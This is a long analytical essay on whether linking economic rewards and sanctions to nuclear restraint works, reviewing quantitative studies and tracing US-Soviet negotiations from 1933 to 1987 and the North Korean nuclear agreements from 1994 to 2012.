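In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons programmes. After Congress made the threat of such sanctions credible by writing them into law in the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start a programme. According to Brown University's profile of the author, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began work on a bomb between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after.

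Sanctions did much worse against existing programmes, succeeding in only 3 of 22 cases in Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points this out in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book.

Selection explains how both findings can be true, because the states that are sanctioned are those that expected the penalty and accepted it. Suppose 50 states consider building a bomb. Forty of them depend on American trade and protection, and the threat of sanctions keeps them from starting. The other ten go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will see one success in ten, although the policy stopped 41 of the 50 states.

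By the same logic, imposed sanctions should work mainly on governments that misjudged the penalty. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern, since both started their programmes before Congress acted, depended heavily on the United States, and stopped under American pressure.

The hidden successes are hard to count, because some of the 40 states might never have built a bomb anyway. A country with American troops on its soil has less need of one, and Bleek and Lorber found that security guarantees reduced the incentive to build nuclear weapons (reported in Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014). Miller replies that although many of these countries already depended on the United States before the late 1970s, dependence began to predict restraint only once the threat was credible.

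However, other things changed in the same decade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology began coordinating their export rules after India's 1974 test. Miller's result holds after controlling for which countries had ratified the NPT. But Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty may also have made sanctions easier to justify against any country, and a country-by-country measure of membership would not capture that effect.

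Another reviewer, the historian Jayita Sarkar, doubts that the threat was as firm as the law implied. President Jimmy Carter used waivers to keep nuclear fuel going to India, and the United States largely ignored Pakistan's nuclear programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. These exceptions weaken the case that leaders everywhere took the threat seriously.

The threat of sanctions may also have lost force since 2000, when Miller's data end. Threatened sanctions deter a state only if complying protects it from them, and CNAS (2019), an American think tank, argues that Washington has repeatedly punished adversaries that did limit their nuclear programmes. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to be less able to make and uphold non-proliferation deals, and to have to concede more for those it gets.

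### How often do sanctions work?

Estimates of the overall success rate of sanctions differ by a factor of about eight. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott examined 115 cases and judged 40 of them successful, or about a third. Robert Pape reviewed the same 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, or about 4 percent of the 115.

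Pape and Hufbauer's team disagreed mainly over what counts as success. Hufbauer's team scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial result to which sanctions had partly contributed could qualify. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands and nothing else, such as military force, explained the concession better.

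| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, used directly or indirectly, decided the outcome | 18 |
| No evidence that the target conceded | 8 |
| A trade dispute, not a sanction for political ends | 6 |
| Unclear | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

About half of the cases Pape rejected are therefore ones in which sanctions and force operated together. For a linked deal, the broader definition is usually more useful, because sanctions relief is normally meant to work as one part of a package. Snapback is closer to Pape's test, because if a state has broken an arms limit and nobody is willing to use force, the restored sanctions have to change its policy by themselves.

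Both counts consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss much of the deterrence that Miller describes. Morgan, Bapat and Krustev (2009) built a dataset for 1971 to 2000 that also includes threats. Their dataset still misses some successes, because a government need not voice a threat that everyone already takes for granted.

### Rewards and nuclear reversal

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2020) examines what led states that had already begun nuclear weapons activity to stop, an outcome known as nuclear reversal. Mehta followed all such states year by year and recorded the political, military and economic rewards they were promised or given, as well as economic and military punishments. The results support the argument that states are more likely to give up a programme when negotiators combine rewards with sanctions and keep military force as an option. A change of leader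 and the state's relationship with the United States also affect the likelihood of reversal.

Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, as Mehta acknowledges, so a handful of them can strongly affect the results. Adding more years to the data does not add more weapons programmes. A country's outcome can also change after researchers record it. By Mehta's account, American incentives at first persuaded India to suspend its pursuit of nuclear weapons, but India became a nuclear-armed state in 1998.

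Selection also biases studies of rewards, but here it probably makes the tool look more effective than it is. Governments tend to offer a deal when the other side seems ready to accept one, often after a new leader takes office. Mehta attributes the 2015 agreement with Iran to both foreign inducements and the election of President Hassan Rouhani. If a new leader would have cut back the programme anyway, the reward will appear in the data to have caused the cut. The bias runs the other way when a government offers rewards only after everything else has failed. Nobody knows which kind of offer is more common, so a simple success rate for inducements would mean little.

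Miller's book concludes that inducements work less well than sanctions. Coe, in *Roundtable XI-9*, finds this unconvincing because a reward raises the value of restraint just as a sanction lowers the value of a bomb. France and Pakistan, the main cases where inducements failed, expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped, which suggests that the offers failed because they were not really conditional. Coe's point is persuasive, but it does not show how well truly conditional rewards work.

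Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, merged 14 datasets into more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. The most common coercive tactics raised the risk of proliferation more than they encouraged reversal, and a tactic's effect depended most on what it signalled about the target's security. These findings and Miller's can both hold, because a known penalty can deter a state that has not yet started a weapons program, but imposing it on a state that already feels threatened can confirm that state's reasons for wanting a bomb.

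### Does civilian nuclear aid spread weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that reactors and training leave a country with equipment and skilled people, which make a bomb cheaper to build and more tempting in a crisis.

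Later work has narrowed or challenged this claim. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) attributes the danger to a smaller class of sensitive assistance, such as help with plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In a study of Yugoslavia under Tito, Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation had hindered the country's weapons effort more than it helped. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller's explanation is that energy programmes give a country more to lose from sanctions and attract monitoring that can expose weapons work.

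The disagreement comes partly from differences in what each author measured. A cooperation agreement may involve little more than training, while an energy programme involves large reactors, foreign fuel and regular inspections. Brown and Kaplow (2014) instead studied the technical help that the IAEA gives its members. They found a strong association between weapons programmes and help related to the fuel cycle, the processes that produce and recycle reactor fuel. Gartzke and Kroenig call this result strongly counterintuitive.

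These associations do not establish whether civilian assistance or interest in weapons came first. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, and would appear in the data as a recipient that later started a weapons programme. Suppliers are also selective. Fuhrmann's earlier thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, partly succeeded in predicting which countries receive civilian nuclear assistance, so recipients and non-recipients differ before any equipment arrives. The safest reading is that the risk depends on the type of technology and the inspection that comes with it, neither of which is visible in a single figure for "nuclear aid".

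### Why inspection and equal rivals are missing

Almost none of these studies measures verification directly. Kaplow (2014) comes close, using data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime to show that the regime's track record affects later compliance. This suggests that states consider how well others are complying before deciding whether to comply themselves. However, the track record includes only violations that someone discovered.

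The value of inspection is unusually hard to estimate because records include only the violations that inspectors catch. In a hypothetical set of 100 agreements with weak inspection, 20 states cheat and inspectors catch 4. In another 100 with strong inspection, deterrence halves the number of cheats to 10, and inspectors catch 8. The records would then show twice as many violations under strong inspection, even though it cut cheating in half. Researchers could correct for this if they knew each inspectorate's chance of catching a cheat, but even the inspectors rarely know it.

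These studies also include few rivals of equal strength. Poast studied negotiations between prospective allies. The deterrent effect Miller finds comes from dependence on the United States, so it has little bearing on a rival that does not rely on American aid or protection. Mehta does include American adversaries, but Iran, Libya and North Korea are all far weaker than the United States. Even in alliance talks, great powers often failed to reach agreement. Russia, Germany, France, Austria and Britain completed between 41 and 54 percent of the alliance negotiations they entered, while Serbia, Poland, Greece and Bulgaria did substantially better. Great-power rivals have exchanged economic benefits for verified arms limits too rarely to calculate a comparable rate.

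## Case history: recognition, trade and arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union have the longest record of linkage between rivals of comparable strength. For more than fifty years, they sometimes tied political, economic and military issues together and sometimes refused to.

### Promises without a judge, 1933

The United States had refused to recognise the Soviet government since the revolution of 1917. President Franklin Roosevelt offered recognition in return for a set of promises, which he and Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, exchanged by letter on 16 November 1933 (Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933, *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov*). Litvinov pledged that Moscow would restrain every organisation it controlled or funded from agitating to overthrow the American political order,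 and would stop groups with that aim from forming or residing on Soviet soil. On religious freedom for Americans in the Soviet Union, he mostly copied out decrees already in force, which required little new from Moscow. The two governments left Soviet debts to later talks (USUBC, *Roosevelt establishes diplomatic relations with Soviet Union, Nov. 16, 1933*).

Roosevelt granted recognition the same day. The letters did not appoint anyone to judge whether the Soviet Union was keeping its commitments, and they set no penalty for breaking them. The debt talks broke down in early 1935. That summer the Communist International, which directed Communist parties abroad, held a congress in Moscow that American Communists attended. Washington protested, and the Soviet government replied that it was not responsible for the organisation.

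Better monitoring would not have helped much, because the congress was public and the two sides disagreed only about who was responsible for it. They had not agreed on who would judge a violation or what the response would be. Roosevelt could still have withheld trade, but the two governments reached a commercial agreement in July 1935 and extended it in July 1936, according to documents listed by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He also had reasons to keep the relationship whatever Moscow did. EBSCO's summary of the episode cites the Depression and the growing threat from Germany and Japan.

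### Nixon and Kissinger's linkage

President Richard Nixon set out a broader kind of linkage two weeks after taking office. In a letter of 4 February 1969, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, he told his secretaries of defense and state that the great issues were "fundamentally interrelated". The previous administration had tried to protect promising negotiations from disputes elsewhere. Nixon thought this let Moscow use arms talks as a safety valve while it made trouble elsewhere. He wanted the timing of talks on strategic (long-range nuclear) weapons to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris talks on Vietnam.

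Nixon never said how much progress would be enough. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told reporters that the president wanted "enough movement" to show good faith, and Nixon assured congressional leaders later that month that progress on one subject was not "a condition" of progress on the other. This vagueness let him reward or punish Moscow as he saw fit, but Soviet leaders could not know what would earn them the benefit. The arrangement barely qualified as a deal with a stated commitment and a test of compliance.

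Moscow wanted arms talks treated on their own merits, and it got them in November 1969 while the Middle East and Vietnam were both unsettled. Real progress came later, on several issues together. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger lists what he and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, produced in their private channel in 1971: an approach to strategic arms limits in May, an agreement on access to Berlin in September and a summit announcement in October. That sequence is consistent with linkage, but equally consistent with both governments simply wanting better relations. Moscow also kept some issues separate when that suited its interests. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still received Nixon for the May 1972 summit, two weeks after Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours.

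Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes the two agreements from the strategic arms talks: an interim freeze on missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. In July 1972 Moscow agreed to buy at least $750 million of American grain over three years, partly on American credit. In October the two governments signed a settlement of the Soviet Union's wartime debts and a trade agreement that promised it normal tariffs.

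None of these texts made trade depend on the missile limits. The only firm economic condition protected Moscow, which could stop paying its wartime debts if it did not receive normal tariffs. The 1972 agreements show that rivals can improve trade and limit arms at the same time, but they did not test whether threatening to restrict trade could keep an arms limit in place.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

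Normal tariffs required an act of Congress. In late 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants a tax that in some cases exceeded ten years' salary, according to The Forward, and that fell mainly on Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the pending trade bill. The amendment made free emigration a key condition for restoring trade benefits to any country with a non-market economy (Pregelj, 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*).

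The proposal had an effect long before it became law. Brezhnev worried that the tax would damage trade with the United States, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed it in closed session on 20 March 1973, days after Jackson introduced his bill. Moscow soon stopped collecting the tax, a concession on an internal matter that it could make without admitting to a bargain.

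Jackson wanted a firmer commitment, so Kissinger, now secretary of state, had to negotiate with him as well as with Moscow. On 18 October 1974, in a letter quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, Kissinger told Jackson that emigration "would begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level". Eight days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, handed Kissinger a letter rejecting this understanding. In December Kissinger told senators that they would have to take the understanding on "faith". *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report written after Moscow published Gromyko's letter, notes that Kissinger had not told the senators about it.

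Meanwhile Congress had reduced the benefit by passing a separate law that capped new lending to the Soviet Union by the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, at $300 million over four years. Moscow had expected up to $8 billion in American credits, according to JTA's *U.S. Says Detente Not Over*, so the cap was under 4 percent of that figure. Dobrynin (1974), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, describes telling Kissinger about the cap over breakfast on 18 December. Kissinger appeared not to know of it, telephoned an aide to confirm it, shouted at him and hung up.

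Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Kissinger explained Moscow's reasons at a news conference on 14 January (transcript, Ford Library, 1975). The 1972 agreement provided for an unconditional end to trade discrimination and a three-year term. Under the new law, the president could waive the emigration rule for only 18 months at first, and only after telling Congress that he had received assurances about Soviet emigration. The Soviet government called this interference in its domestic affairs and warned that it would repudiate any claim that it had given such assurances.

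Kissinger added that the credit cap had "undoubtedly" been an important factor. JTA's *Jackson* reported that the amendment's sponsors went further and blamed credit rather than emigration. They had an interest in saying so, just as Moscow had an interest in presenting the rejection as a matter of principle. Kissinger's guess is more convincing than either account. He thought Soviet leaders had decided that everything they stood to gain from the trade relationship was not worth the intrusion it required.

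### What happened to emigration

Jewish emigration began to fall in 1974, while Congress was still debating the bill, and then rose and fell widely over the next sixteen years. The counts below come from three JTA articles, *Jewish Emigration from the Soviet Union Sets New Record in 1979*, *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* and *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*, and from the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

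| Year | Jewish emigrants | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,733 | Congress debates the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,221 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1979 | 51,320 | The two sides sign a second strategic arms treaty |
| 1986 | 914 | Soviet troops are fighting in Afghanistan |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Mikhail Gorbachev is liberalising the Soviet Union |

The amendment was law in every year from 1975 to 1990, so its existence alone cannot explain both the 914 emigrants and the 213,042. The encyclopedia article argues, more subtly, that emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted trade and other benefits from Washington, as in 1978–79 and 1989–91. This is plausible for 1979, although relations were already deteriorating then. It is weaker for 1990, because Gorbachev was also loosening many controls that no American law addressed.

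The low figure for 1975 may also reflect American advice. Dobrynin (1975), in *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*, reports that Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, at a lunch the day after Kissinger's news conference, advised Moscow not to increase emigration for the time being. They wanted to show Congress that the Soviet Union did not link emigration to trade. This is one diplomat's report to his superiors, and it does not show that Moscow acted on the advice. If the report is accurate, the administration was privately working against the incentive that Congress had just created.

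The economic penalty was also lighter than it looked. JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade* reported from State Department figures that American trade with the Soviet Union grew vastly even without the agreement. In a speech covered in JTA's *Kissinger*, Kissinger complained that other industrial countries had supplied credit and technology instead.

### How Gorbachev separated the missile treaty from missile defence

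In the 1980s Moscow was the side insisting on a link. The dispute was over medium-range missiles, chiefly the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Western Europe and the American Pershing IIs that NATO deployed in response. When Gorbachev met President Ronald Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he in effect accepted Reagan's own proposal to eliminate them. However, the Soviet military had agreed to this only as part of a package, according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. The package also required the United States to keep to the ABM Treaty and accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

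Over the next four months the link lost much of its value to Moscow. Soviet scientists persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev would have to sign a separate missile treaty soon to get a larger one on strategic weapons before Reagan left office. The Politburo discussed the question on 26 February 1987, and the National Security Archive has published notes of the meeting as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Yegor Ligachev, a senior colleague, argued that cutting the medium-range missiles at once would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defences, and Gorbachev agreed. But he wavered later in the meeting, saying that Moscow needed the SS-20s to delay SDI. He also asked whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, and Dobrynin told him that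 the Americans wanted neither. By the end of the meeting Gorbachev had decided to "untie the package".

For the Soviet Union, removing the Pershing IIs was enough of a reward for giving up the SS-20s, so the treaty did not need to cover a second subject. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that the Pershing IIs could reach Moscow within five minutes, and compared them to a gun held to the head.

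Moscow still gave something up by separating the subjects. In April 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include the Oka, a new missile that the Soviets had tested to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Gorbachev agreed without consulting his top military negotiator, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Okas. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime". Western governments also had second thoughts, because giving up missiles would leave them more exposed to the larger Soviet conventional forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Gorbachev complained that May of "an endless chain of more and more linkages".

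Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It was the first arms agreement between the two countries with intrusive inspections, according to the State Department history *Milestones*. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, and each side stationed a team outside one of the other's missile plants. Moscow had offered inspection "anytime anywhere" that March, which was more than Washington would accept. So even the more open of the two societies had secrets it would not expose for verification. The right to inspect lapsed in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended in August 2019, when the American withdrawal took effect.

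### Did linkage fail, or only some demands?

The evidence that linkage works between equals is mixed. Linkage worked when the Politburo retreated on the emigration tax, and it may have contributed to the progress of 1971 and 1972. But the promises of 1933 went unenforced, Moscow turned down trade in 1975, and the missile treaty followed within ten months of Gorbachev's decision to stop tying it to SDI.

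Kissinger blamed Congress's approach. Soviet leaders could bargain over missiles as equals, but the amendment required them to let an American president vouch publicly for how they treated their own citizens. Congress also added its terms after the two governments had signed. Moscow had expected normal tariffs since October 1972, so by Baldwin's test, offering them in return for emigration was closer to a punishment than a reward. Musgrave suggests that a president's independence from the legislature may matter more for resisting a link than for forcing one. That fits 1974, when President Gerald Ford and Kissinger could not keep emigration out of their trade agreement. Jackson did not think he had destroyed anything valuable. In JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*, he argued that genuine détente required freer movement of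 people as well as of machinery and wheat.

Kissinger's explanation fits Jackson-Vanik, though it also conveniently excuses his own policy. It cannot explain Reykjavik, where the demand concerned weapons and no legislature had altered the terms. The link failed there because Reagan valued SDI more than anything Gorbachev offered for it. In both cases the benefit was too small for what was demanded, which explains the failures better than any general rule about linkage, legislatures or internal affairs.

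That judgement rests on a few episodes involving the same two states. Nobody can tell whether Moscow would have accepted the emigration terms if Congress had not restricted credits, because the law setting the terms and the law restricting credits reached the president within weeks of each other. The INF Treaty shows that hostile nuclear powers can agree to intrusive inspection without any economic payment, but not what a payment would have added. Washington did not make a trade benefit depend on a verified limit on Soviet weapons in any of these episodes.

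## Case history: North Korea from 1994 to the present

In 1994 the United States promised North Korea reactors and fuel oil if it halted plutonium production and let international inspectors monitor the halt. The halt lasted eight years, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has carried out five more tests since.

In 1992 North Korea, a member of the NPT, declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let the inspectors examine two sites that appeared to hold waste from the separation, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon before the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

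### The order of steps in the Agreed Framework

The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons plutonium than North Korea's own graphite-moderated design. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan founded a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to supply the reactors and oil. According to KEDO, the freeze covered one small working reactor, two much larger ones under construction and an unfinished reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel.

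| When | North Korea's step | The other side's step | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | Freeze the reactors and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring | Start oil deliveries and ease limits on trade | The freeze held until December 2002; Washington eased some sanctions in 2000 |
| During construction | Keep the freeze | Deliver oil every year and build the reactors' non-nuclear parts | Oil came, often late; KEDO had poured the foundations |
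| Before key nuclear parts arrived | Let the IAEA account for all nuclear material, past and present | Deliver the parts | Not reached |
| By the end of the project | Finish dismantling the old facilities | Finish the second reactor | Not reached |
| As the two sides settled other disputes | Open a liaison office, then exchange ambassadors | The same | Neither side had opened an office |

This sequence left both sides with something to withhold. North Korea could restart its reactor, and KEDO could stop the oil or hold back parts the new reactors could not run without. But it also meant that nobody would learn how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994, the question that had caused the crisis, until construction of the new reactors was well advanced.

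In his *Letter of Assurances*, President Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the interim energy. The deal was an executive agreement, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, Clinton depended heavily on Congress to carry it out.

### Late oil and unfinished reactors

By July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million tons of oil at a cost of $222 million, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. A full year's supply would have met about 45 percent of the country's heavy fuel oil needs in 1996. Deliveries were erratic. KEDO met the yearly deadline of 21 October in 1996 but finished the 1997 quota three months late and the 1998 quota four months late. In some months it shipped nothing, and in October 1996 it shipped over a fifth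 of a year's supply to ports that could not unload large quantities quickly.

KEDO, which paid for the oil from members' contributions, was short of money. In 1998, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652* put its debt from previous years at $47 million. In February 1999, KEDO gave North Korea a timetable for the first time, at the North's request, but warned that the dates depended on the legislatures that supplied the money. North Korea had caused some of the trouble itself, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, thought the North's muted public reaction to one missed deadline might reflect its own part in the delay.

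North Korea had agreed to burn the heavy fuel oil only for heat and electricity. The oil was a fairly safe inducement because refiners can extract little petrol or diesel from it. KEDO monitored its use by putting flow meters in the seven plants that burned it and sending staff to read them. However, nobody metered the oil in storage or in transit, and the metering equipment at the plant that burned the most was out of action from January to April 1999. American officials told GAO that perhaps 5 percent of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses, a tolerable loss for a benefit of this kind.

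The reactors fell much further behind. The Agreed Framework set a 2003 target for the first one, but the main construction contract, worth about $4.2 billion, took effect only in February 2000, according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*. Sokolski (2000) reported that American officials by then hoped to finish the first reactor in 2007. In April 2000 North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site because the two sides could not agree on the workers' contract terms. The builders brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan to replace them, according to KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002). KEDO did not pour the foundations until August 2002.

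IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon and confirmed that the frozen plants stayed shut, but they had no right to search the rest of the country. When American intelligence suspected a secret reactor in tunnels at Kumchang-ri, Washington had to negotiate a separate visit, and in May 1999 an American team found the tunnels empty. The United States denied paying for this access, but few observers believed the denial. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2012) reports that American food aid rose from 200,000 tons in 1998 to 695,000 tons in 1999. The episode showed that North Korea would sometimes open a site outside the agreement, and that the suspicions behind such requests could be wrong.

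### The enrichment dispute of 2002

In October 2002 American officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The officials reported that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so.

The Agreed Framework's freeze covered only the graphite reactors and related plants. North Korea also agreed in the Framework to carry out a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced both reprocessing and enrichment facilities. An enrichment programme therefore broke the deal, but inspectors were not checking compliance with that part of it.

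The Agreed Framework collapsed in less than two months. In November 2002, KEDO's board voted to stop oil shipments from December. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 7 January 2003, the United States offered to discuss how North Korea could meet its obligations (Congressional Research Service, 2003), but North Korea had already removed the monitoring seals and cameras. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January and restarted its Yongbyon reactor.

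The reactor project took longer to end. PBS (2003) reported that South Korea had invested $1 billion in it and was reluctant to end it, so in November 2003 KEDO's members settled on a one-year suspension, which they later renewed. The last eighty workers left in January 2006, according to Brookings (2006), and KEDO formally ended the project that May. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test that October.

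### "Action for action"

By 2005, the negotiations had expanded into the Six-Party Talks among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. In the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005), North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The others offered energy, trade and steps toward normal relations. The parties agreed to proceed in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

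The rule applies the reasoning behind tranches to both sides' concessions, but the statement did not specify which action by one side would be exchanged for which action by the other. The other parties agreed only to discuss providing a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time", and the next day North Korea announced that it would not give up its weapons until it had received one.

A US sanction imposed outside the talks then stalled them. Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a suspected money launderer for North Korea. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and other banks began to avoid doing business with the country. Washington called this law enforcement and kept it separate from the talks, but Pyongyang treated it as a breach of the new bargain and stayed away for more than a year, during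 which it tested a nuclear bomb.

The six governments agreed on specific steps in February 2007. *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Nautilus Institute, 2007) gave North Korea 60 days to shut and seal Yongbyon and readmit the IAEA, while the others began shipping 50,000 tons of fuel oil. In the next phase, North Korea would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable its facilities, and its total aid would rise to the equivalent of a million tons of fuel oil. The agreement also limited linkage between issues. Five working groups would handle subjects such as disarmament and relations with Japan, and in principle slow progress in one should not affect the others.

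Arms Control Association's *Phase II* explains that North Korea missed the 60-day deadline because of the Macau money. Washington had agreed to release it, but a government that lifts a sanction cannot order private banks to act on the change, and banks were afraid to handle the money. The transfer went through only in June, with help from the US Federal Reserve and a Russian bank, and the IAEA verified the shutdown in July. The sum was trivial compared with the cost of a reactor, but the trouble transferring it delayed the deal by about three months.

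In October 2007 the parties set out the next exchange in *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Xinhua, 2007). North Korea would disable three Yongbyon facilities and provide a "complete and correct" declaration of its programmes by 31 December. "In parallel", the United States would meet its commitments to begin removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism and to stop applying the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime embargo law. The text did not mention a protocol for checking the declaration.

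### The missing protocol, 2008

North Korea delivered its declaration on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. The same day, President George W. Bush stopped applying the embargo law to North Korea and told Congress he intended to take the country off the terrorism list. The U.S. State Department's *North Korea* (2008) stated that the declaration "will now be subject to verification".

That summer Washington added a condition, with a spokesperson saying in August that North Korea would stay on the list until the two sides had a strong verification regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*. Both governments had a reasonable case. North Korea could point out that the 2007 agreements required a declaration and disablement but not a verification protocol, and the United States could answer that it could not know whether a declaration was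 complete and correct without checking it. Pyongyang shut monitors out of Yongbyon's key facilities and, the Arms Control Association reported, began restoring its ability to separate plutonium.

The American envoy, Christopher Hill, visited Pyongyang in early October 2008 and returned with what Washington described as an agreement. On 11 October, the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) said that inspectors could use scientific procedures, "including sampling and forensic activities", and visit undeclared sites by mutual consent. It also said that the terms were in a joint document "and certain other understandings", and that the six parties still had to adopt a protocol.

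In the U.S. State Department's *Briefing on North Korea* (2008), officials insisted that they had obtained every element they sought but declined to show anyone the text of the agreement. Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary for verification, said that North Korea had agreed to let inspectors take samples out of the country. She also acknowledged that the declared sites did not account for all of its nuclear programme.

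On 13 November North Korea denied having agreed to sampling. Its foreign ministry said that inspectors could visit sites, confirm documents and interview technicians, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*. The six parties had named the same three methods in a July communiqué, which required unanimous agreement for any others. The Korea Times (2008) reported that an American official conceded there was no written, audio or video evidence that North Korea had promised to allow sampling.

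Sampling mattered because it can reveal what a plant did in the past. It had exposed the discrepancy in 1992, so North Korea knew what it would be conceding. At the last round of talks, in December, China proposed vaguer wording, such as "scientific verification procedures", and North Korea rejected that too.

By then Washington had no oil shipments left to withhold, because it had finished delivering its 200,000 tons that month, according to Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*. It asked the other countries to withhold theirs. Russia said it was surprised and promised to complete its share, and China also continued. Japan had never sent any, because of a dispute over citizens North Korea had abducted decades earlier, so the rule that one subject should not hold up another had already failed. North Korea had received about 60 percent of the promised aid and completed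 eight of the eleven agreed disablement steps. Its complaint that disablement had run ahead of the fuel deliveries was fair on those figures, although the steps were not equally important.

Delisting was the one benefit that Washington had expressly held back for verification, and it gave that up for a promise it did not have in writing. An American official argued at the October briefing that delisting had not reduced US leverage because many other sanctions remained, but no agreed text offered to lift those sanctions in return for sampling. If Washington had insisted on a signature, North Korea might well have refused, and the talks would have failed in October instead of December. The ambiguity allowed two more months of disablement. North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009, left the talks when the UN Security Council condemned the launch, and tested a second bomb in May.

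### Food in 2012 and sanctions in 2019

The next attempt was smaller. On 29 February 2012, North Korea announced a moratorium on nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States announced 240,000 tons of food aid. The United States planned to send 20,000 tons a month, mostly as products such as corn-soy blend that officials and soldiers would be less likely to steal. The two governments issued separate statements that did not match. Manyin and Nikitin note that North Korea's statement left out the plutonium facilities.

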